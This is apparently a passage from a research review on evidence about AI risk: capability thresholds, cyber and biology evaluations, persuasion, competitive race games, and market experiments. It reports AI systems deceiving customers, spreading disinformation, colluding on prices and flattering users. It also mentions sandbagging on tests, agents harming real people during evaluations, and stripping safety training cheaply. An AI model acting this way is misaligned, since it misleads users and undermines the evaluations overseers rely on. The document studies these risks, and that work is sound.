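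Economic models of racing show what might push developers across a capability threshold too early. In these models, the prize, the number of rivals and what each firm knows about the others determine how soon somebody builds a dangerous system and how much safety research comes first. Without the reward for arriving first, developers in Gan's model would take about three times as long to reach the threshold. People therefore have a reason to consider both competition policy and what the systems can do, whether they fear a capability threshold or blame commercial incentives.

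The models leave out staff who refuse to work on a project, customers who demand proof of safety, and governments with armies. The firms in them are also unusually calculating. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) instead test how people and language models behave in such races.

Perhaps the largest simplification is that firms in most of these models know how dangerous their work is. If the true chance of disaster in the original two-firm example were 0.9 and both firms knew it, both would pause without any agreement, because pausing would be better whatever the other did. If both believed the chance was only 0.5, they would race, and each firm's true expected payoff would be 5 instead of the 45 it would get if both paused. Evidence about what the systems can do would then be enough to stop them. If the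 true chance were 0.5 and both knew it, more evidence wouldn't stop them, and they would need an agreement that each could trust the other to keep.

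## Experiments on dangerous capabilities

AI developers have to estimate the chance of disaster, which the firms in a theoretical model of an AI race know or think they know. Developers do this mainly by testing new AI systems for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe. Many have promised in writing to take precautions if a system scores too high on these tests.

### Promises with a trigger

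After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks containing such promises. Under a typical framework, the developer sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, tests its models against it, and adds safeguards once a model reaches it. These may include tighter security against theft of the parameters, filters that block certain answers, or access for vetted customers only. If the developer cannot get the safeguards working, it is supposed to stop training or releasing the model until it can.

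A few thresholds are exact enough to check. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is met when an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most companies use vaguer phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. If an experiment found that novices did 40 per cent better with a model's help, nobody could tell from such a framework whether the model had reached the threshold.

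That assessment, from December 2025, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. No company set a firm number for how well its safeguards had to work, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Only four made fairly clear promises to halt development if safeguards failed, and one of those, xAI, wrote that it "may" shut a system down.

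The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful developer with a vague document would score badly. They also predate the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026. The assessors work for SaferAI, which helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved the right to judge their safeguards against those of competitors. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer had released an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, because its own model would then add little risk. This is reasonable for one developer, since withholding help that is available elsewhere protects few people. But if every developer follows the same rule, they can all lower their safeguards to match the least careful one. A developer's response when its model crosses a capability threshold then depends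 partly on who else is in the market.

### Thresholds in law

Dangerous ability is hard to measure, so many lawmakers have chosen to measure the amount of computation used in training instead. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can work out this figure before training begins. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call it a coarse measure because developers keep getting more ability from the same computation. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, a model of the same ability will take about a ninth as many in two years, well below the threshold.

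California's SB-53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that also covers internal deployment, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they break it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Violations are also hard to prove when a framework says only that the company "may consider" something.

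A revenue test applies to the firm, and Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the firm should be the main object of regulation, with triggers such as its spending on AI research. The case is strongest for dangers that arise before release. Whether thieves can steal a model, or staff can use it without supervision, depends on the company's own practices. A model also changes during development. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a few weeks apart, and the later one completed a simulated attack that the earlier one could not. If the law had required only one test per model, that test might have missed the difference.

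Regulating firms works less well once a model's parameters are public. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open-weight model using less than $200 of computing. Rules that apply to firms above a certain revenue would not cover someone who did this at home. Rules for firms can govern what developers do internally, but whether to publish a model's parameters still has to depend on what that model can do.

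### Does dangerous ability jump?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported that some abilities were "emergent", meaning that they were absent in small language models but present in larger ones. In arithmetic, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then climbed steeply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued in 2023 that many of these jumps resulted from how the tests were scored. If only a fully correct sum earns a point, a model that gets most of the digits right scores zero. When they gave credit for each correct digit, scores rose steadily as models grew.

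The harsh scoring is often right for dangerous abilities, as in the earlier example of a 20-step attack. The table gives figures for a 32-step task, assuming each step is equally hard and the first failure ends the attempt.

| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19.4% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52.4% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72.5% |

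Improving from 95 to 98 per cent a step makes a model 2.7 times as likely to complete the task.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

AISI researchers built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and they estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model became the first to capture the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

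Steady improvement could account for most of this. Under the table's assumptions, the older model's average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95 per cent per step, and the newer model's average of 22 to just under 98 per cent. At those rates, the older model would finish about 22 per cent of the time and the newer one about 46 per cent. Both did somewhat worse, perhaps because a few steps are much harder than the rest. Real steps are also not independent, and a model can sometimes go back and try again, so the fit shows only that the result does not require a leap in the underlying skill.

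Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, which gives an interval from 26 to 88 per cent. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The evidence that the later version was better comes partly from a second simulated network, which the later version captured in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one had not captured.

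Tests of shorter tasks suggest fast progress without an obvious break. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI scored GPT-5.4 at 52.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 71.4 per cent on single expert-level tasks. On the 32-step network, however, OpenAI's models went from no complete attacks with GPT-5.4 to 3 in 10 with GPT-5.5.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they belong to a new, faster trend, partly because the test had become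 too easy. It contained only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

The 32-step network was poorly protected, so AISI spent five months building one with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models captured the new network in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. AISI had expected the network to last longer. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying "it was solved the first time we used it".

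Without scores for partial progress, we can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol was close to succeeding or nowhere near, so the change from never to always succeeding between one generation of models and the next may be less sudden than it looks. Whether the improvement was sudden or gradual may not matter much to a company that has to defend itself, because a gradual improvement that turns a harmless model into a dangerous one within months leaves about as little time to prepare.

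But the defenders in these tests were weaker than many real ones. The harder network had automatic protection but no people watching it, was smaller than most companies' networks, and contained a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

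People watching a network could make a large difference, because an attacker has to go unnoticed at every step. If a model made no mistakes but had a 5 per cent chance of being noticed and stopped at each of 32 steps, about 19 per cent of its attacks would succeed. Someone who attacked 20 companies with such defences could still expect to take over about four of their networks, and at a few hundred dollars an attempt, many people could afford to try.

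Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated when it treated Mythos Preview as too dangerous for ordinary release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that they pointed to GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of cyber tests. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not have a long lead over its rivals, but weak evidence that the model's cyber capabilities were harmless, since two developers can cross the same threshold within weeks of each other.

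### Novices in a biology laboratory

Software can attempt a simulated cyberattack by itself, but a person still has to do the laboratory work of growing a microbe. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people with almost no laboratory experience. They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

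For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, using harmless stand-ins. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues also found signs of a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps they tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a lower chance of success, no effect and a doubling.

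The trial was too small for such difficult work. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its failure to find a significant effect is therefore much weaker evidence against an effect than one might expect from a trial of 153 people.

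Even a modest effect can matter when many people try. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 70 would-be attackers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so the chance that at least one would succeed was 7 per cent. If each were 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to 9 per cent, and if each were 2.6 times as likely, it would rise to 17 per cent. These figures assume that help with laboratory tasks carries over to a whole attack, which is doubtful because the trial supplied the equipment and materials that an attacker would have to find.

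The trial does not show how much models of late 2026 help novices. Participants often got wrong answers from the models when choosing genetic material for an experiment, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. But part of the problem lay with the users. Two in five of those with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work, those who used the models more did no better, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. A model that is much better at answering questions will not help somebody who does not know what to ask, though one that watches through a camera and corrects mistakes might. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

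### Thresholds that developers say they have reached

Developers have usually applied a threshold's safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had reached it. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because, it said, it could no longer rule out that the model gave dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model did. Its evidence included an experiment in which people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. This effect is much larger than the central estimate in Hong and colleagues' trial, but the experiment tested only planning, which is much easier than carrying out a plan.

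OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 by treating its ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" level in biology. It did the same for cyberattacks in its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The September 2026 announcement *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the higher "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined that level partly as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

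AISI's harder network is a fair test of part of this definition, because the models received an objective and had to work out how to achieve it. The result supports OpenAI's judgement, but it comes from one small simulated network, and AISI published it three months after OpenAI made its decision.

Outsiders have less evidence to judge by when a developer says that a model has not reached a threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, concluded that without safeguards the model could greatly help well-resourced attackers but did not reach the company's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A developer has a commercial reason to conclude that a model is below a threshold, since crossing one may mean losing customers. An admission of danger is therefore more credible, although it can also advertise how powerful a product is. None of the twelve frameworks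 in the December 2025 assessment included a promise that the company would not interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

### Persuasion and forecasting

Experiments can also test whether AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will not, especially when the trained people work in teams with simple software. They argue that these tasks, unlike chess, leave little room for a machine to win by calculating more.

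The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI systems by 12.9.

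The debaters remained about 4 points behind the AI even after coaching, in which they practised against it and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The gap disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally it replied almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

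In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers who had worked on the charity's behalf raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by 21 pence.

The AI won largely by producing more material in the same time, which counts against the reasoning behind the prediction. The results do not refute the prediction itself, because changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's own interests. Giving away money comes closer, but the sums were pennies and many people are glad to help a children's charity. The debaters also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind teams with tools. A fairer test would pit the AI against a campaign office with a library of ready answers and ask people to make a larger sacrifice.

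Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared too. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change an election, but millions of people talk to the same few chatbots every week, and nobody has yet measured the effect of repeated conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply the models could gain influence even if everyone had equal access, because these companies decide which positions a model will argue for. In that case, the danger would come from the models' ability to persuade combined with a few companies' control over them.

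Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still held in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Its scores are based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so zero is perfect and always answering "50 per cent" earns 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. But the institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued, so results from 2025 are a poor guide to the present.

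Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than people, so a model that only matched the superforecasters would not refute them. ForecastBench also includes computer-generated questions based on sources such as economic data, and a model may have an advantage on these that it lacks in forecasting an election. If the best human teams start using AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it will become hard to arrange a contest between people and machines.

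### Outside the laboratory

An experiment can show that a model can do something when a researcher asks it to. How much harm follows also depends on how many people want to do it, whether they can get the model without its safeguards, and how quickly their targets recover. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, whereas a political campaign would first have to get voters to answer its messages.

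Laboratory tests can also underestimate a danger. AISI found that models were still making progress on its simulated networks when they reached their computing limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further. A model that recognised a test might deliberately do badly. The tests can also cause harm themselves. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents with internet access acted against real people.

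The larger gap is harms that nobody thought to test for. Most of the twelve frameworks covered two to four kinds of danger, and none committed the company to a process for finding others. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions and the delusions some users developed with chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted had not happened when they wrote in 2025.

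Capability tests are least useful for gradual harm. To find out whether a hospital group loses the ability to work without AI, researchers would have to follow many hospitals for years, some with AI and some without, and then switch the AI off. No frontier developer could finish such a trial before releasing its next model, so evidence about dependence has to come mostly from systems that people already use.

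## Experiments on competitive and commercial incentives

Incentives are easier to study in a laboratory than gradual dependence on AI, because researchers can change what people or models stand to gain and observe how they respond. These experiments give evidence on whether competition reduces safety effort and whether a model that has to win customers will mislead them.

### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the economists' AI race into an online game. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned more points that round whatever the rival did. After five rounds, the game had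 a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 points, usually far more than players had earned during the rounds.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would play more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either. The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk made no significant difference. If the game lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe, one Unsafe round is enough to win. That round carries a 10 per cent risk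 of a setback when the maximum is 90 per cent, and about 7 per cent when it is 60. A player who means to play Unsafe only once therefore has almost the same reason to do it in both groups.

The rival's last move best predicted what participants chose. The estimates imply that if half of them chose Unsafe after a rival who was level with them played Safe, about 65 per cent would choose it after that rival played Unsafe. Participants who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

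The evidence that falling behind mattered is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those a step further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this association was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among people who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated association was slightly in the opposite direction. The setback also applied only to players who won or tied, so somebody far behind could play Unsafe at no risk unless they caught up. Players who were behind may have chosen Unsafe for that reason rather than from fear of losing. All these patterns come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed.

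Every participant had a rival and a prize, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. A version with no rival, or with a smaller prize, would have tested that directly. An Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas in most economic models of the AI race the hazard falls on everyone.

### Models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17 per cent of GPT-5-nano's choices, 33 per cent of Claude Opus 5's and 83 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's. People averaged 56 per cent, and individuals varied far more than copies of most models did. Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to the rival's last move, as people did, while two of the Gemini models responded most to the stated level of risk.

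Gan's economic model predicts more danger with more developers, but the language models did not become steadily less safe as the number of players rose from three to five. A player's position had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last than when it was leading, but it chose Unsafe more often when leading if the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk.

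It is doubtful that such choices reflect strategy. Pham and colleagues tested how well an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. They did not report the same test for the other seven models. Models may therefore be responding to the word "unsafe" rather than to the incentive, which is a reason for caution about every experiment that uses language models to stand in for companies.

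### Training models to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models instead of giving them a game to play. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write competing sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers, all GPT-4o mini with different biographies, commented on the pitches and chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning pitches, and in a second method also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign statements for election candidates and social-media posts about news stories. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

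To detect misconduct, El and Zou gave GPT-4o each message and the product description, biography or article it was based on, and asked whether the message misrepresented the facts or was otherwise harmful. The table gives the results of the second method. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that training made no difference.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after | Other misconduct, before and after |
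|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist rhetoric: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist rhetoric: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging harm: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging harm: 1.0% → 1.4% |

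The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where the number of posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, although the news report gave the death toll as 78. But Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter.

The headline figures are less reliable than they appear. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The election figures combine one model's gain with the other model's misconduct. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and averaged the results. In two of the runs, GPT-4o flagged exactly the same share of Llama's sales pitches before and after the training that produced the 14 per cent figure, so the whole increase comes from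 a single run.

El and Zou also checked 100 messages by hand, 20 for each kind of misconduct, and agreed with GPT-4o on 88. That is reasonable accuracy for common faults, but 20 messages are too few to detect a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2 per cent, and misrepresentation in sales is about that rare.

The results also depended on how the simulated audience was described. When El and Zou described customers and voters by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of with a biography, the trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 per cent on average and populist rhetoric by 19 per cent. Encouragement of harm fell slightly and disinformation in elections did not change on average, so models can evidently learn to win without lying more.

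In the one task that El and Zou tested with real people, participants chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This supports the use of simulated customers to measure persuasion. It does not show that false claims caused this preference, since people may simply have liked the style.

### When lying costs sales

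El and Zou's customers could not return a product or warn anyone else about the seller. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace where buyers could complain. Models acting as merchants saw some of a product's true features and wrote a listing to compete with rivals. Even when told to be honest, they invented features at rates of 63 to 80 per cent under competitive pressure.

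The researchers then let complaints lower a merchant's star rating, which reduced its sales. Whenever the rating fell, they sent the merchant a note asking it to reconsider what might have caused the drop. Every model they tested invented much less. Merchants whose ratings stayed high whatever they wrote kept inventing. Notes sent at the same times without mentioning reputation did not account for the change. Stating the rating rule in the prompt was not enough to make the models reason about correcting themselves.

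This is the best evidence here against a simple race to the bottom, because the same models became more honest in a market that punished lies. But the punishment works only if buyers eventually notice the lies, and the researchers set how often they did. A buyer can tell when a "waterproof" watch has stopped working, but may never learn that a "clinically tested" cream wasn't tested.

Other experiments also suggest that commercial pressure does not always increase lying, or that lying does not always help the liar. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a short period of training that rewarded business results raised the rate of deception by only 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, while one form of training for honesty reduced it. Bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) deceived in most cases without permission.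 Explicit permission made them lie more but did not help them win. By contrast, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that bargaining agents deceived strategically in simulation and warns that training for financial gain could produce such deception in real use.

### Training on approval

A chatbot company also has an incentive to please its existing users. In the last stage of training, developers train the model on comparisons that record which of two answers people prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this stage could teach the model to flatter. *Position* (2026), which argues for models that serve users' long-term well-being, calls this a predictable failure and cites OpenAI's withdrawal of over-flattering updates.

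*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. The study measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, or gave a user excessive emotional support. Flattery was mostly present before the preference-training stage began. That stage increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

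The largest late increase came, unexpectedly, from a training stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. After this stage, one model, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 94 per cent of the time, up from 82 per cent after preference training.

These results are evidence against blaming flattery on users' preferences alone. They are weaker evidence about companies that train directly on customers' ratings or on how long customers keep chatting, because the three models learned from fixed sets of comparisons. Commercial incentives could also affect the earlier stages of training, because developers choose the example answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues point out that developers gain from the extra use that flattery brings, while users bear most of the harm.

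*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to sound warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. The training rewarded warmth rather than approval or profit, so the experiment is relevant to commercial incentives only if companies choose warmth because customers like it.

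### Prices without an agreement

Sellers can also harm customers by jointly keeping prices high. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested four language models in a simulated market where each unit cost 1.00 to make. If every seller considered only the current round, the price would settle at 1.33 and each would earn 0.08 a round. At 2.05, the price a monopolist would choose, each would earn 0.20. But a seller that dropped to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34, so the high price lasts only if sellers expect their rivals to respond to a price cut.

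In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could reach high prices without communicating. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that Fish and colleagues then tested whether language models would reach high prices without being designed to. The GPT-4 agents did so quickly, and their written plans mentioned a wish to avoid price wars.

In Lee's experiment, the instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The models could not communicate and saw only their own notes and the results of the last 20 rounds. Markets made up entirely of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, those of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72 per cent, and those of DeepSeek's model 24 per cent. GPT-5-nano set prices above even the monopoly level and lost sales, so it gained no extra profit and its customers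 were no better off.

Lee found that mixing models from different suppliers usually did not prevent collusion, though it should have if the cause were every seller using the same model. Markets with two kinds of model were on average about as collusive as markets with one. Adding Gemini made them more collusive, because it started with high prices and the other models priced just below it. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

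Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, are more optimistic that differences between sellers weaken collusion. Two agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and told to value future profits set prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10 per cent when one agent valued only present profits, and to 7 per cent when one had less information about its rival's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices, since the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

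The number of sellers is an unreliable guide, since Lee's four copies of Claude kept most of a monopoly's extra profit. How a company deploys an agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that saw recent prices, including their rival's, and set a new price each round kept prices high. When the competing agents all received a summary instead and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds, prices drifted down towards cost. A regulator that examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

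It is also unclear whether telling agents not to collude is enough. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. But Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did.

### From simulated markets to companies

Laboratory findings on pricing have the best support from real markets. Lee cites Assad and colleagues, who studied German petrol stations and found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software was older and simpler than a language model. Keppo and colleagues say there is no large-scale public data yet on companies using language models to set prices, because the practice is too new.

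The findings on deception and safety effort are harder to apply to real companies. The people in the race game played online for points, the trained models were small, and most of the sellers were the cheapest model versions available. A company has to consider courts, regulators, staff and future customers, but it also has far more to gain from winning, so it could behave better or worse than the simulation suggests. A more capable model might predict that lying will eventually reduce its sales, or it might tell lies that nobody detects.

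The training method in *Moloch's Bargain* is more realistic than its simulated market. Companies already try many versions of an advertisement and keep the one that sells best. If they train a model on the best-selling versions, it can become less honest without anyone deciding to deceive. Some companies limit such training. OpenAI blocked El and Zou from training one of its models on election material, but they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

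These experiments show that rewarding AI models for winning can lead to deception or high prices that nobody asked for, even when the models are far below any dangerous capability threshold. They cannot show how often this happens in real markets. The 63 per cent rate comes from a marketplace that researchers designed to give sellers a reason to deceive, so it can't be used as an estimate for online shops. Such an estimate would require checking the claims of many real sellers before and after they adopted AI agents, and comparing markets with different levels of competition.

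The link to catastrophe is even weaker. Only the race game involved a trade-off between safety and speed, and its players risked only their own earnings. People might take more care if a mistake would hurt others, or less if someone else would share the loss. Changing one rule in Fernández Domingos and Han's game, so that one player's setback wipes out both players' earnings, could test this.

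## What deployed systems have done so far

If harm builds up through ordinary use, some of it should be visible by now, and it should grow as people and organisations rely on AI more. That growth is hard to track, because individuals have adopted AI much faster than firms.

### Fast users and slow firms

The US Census Bureau surveys American businesses about AI every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on this survey, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in some part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. Firms expected the share to reach 22 per cent within six months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it between 17 and 20 per cent up to early May, and responses to the same question put it at 22 per cent in July, about what firms had forecast. If the share keeps growing by half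 a percentage point a month, half of American firms will use AI by early 2031. It may happen sooner, since adoption often speeds up once a technology is familiar.

Older figures from the survey are not comparable with these. In November 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart joining the two series would show a jump caused partly by the change in wording.

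Workers report using AI at a much higher rate than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure with a survey of individuals, in which about 41 per cent said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Part of the gap arises because the Census figure counts each firm once, regardless of its size. The 18 per cent of firms that used AI employed 32 per cent of workers, so they were on average about twice the size of the others. Some of the remaining gap may come from people who use a chatbot at work although their firm has not adopted one. Private use has grown faster still. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 800 million from later that year.

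The claim that slow diffusion gives society time to adapt holds up better for hospitals and ministries than for consumer products, because once hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, its supplier can change the chatbot's behaviour towards all of them within days.

### An update that flattered its users

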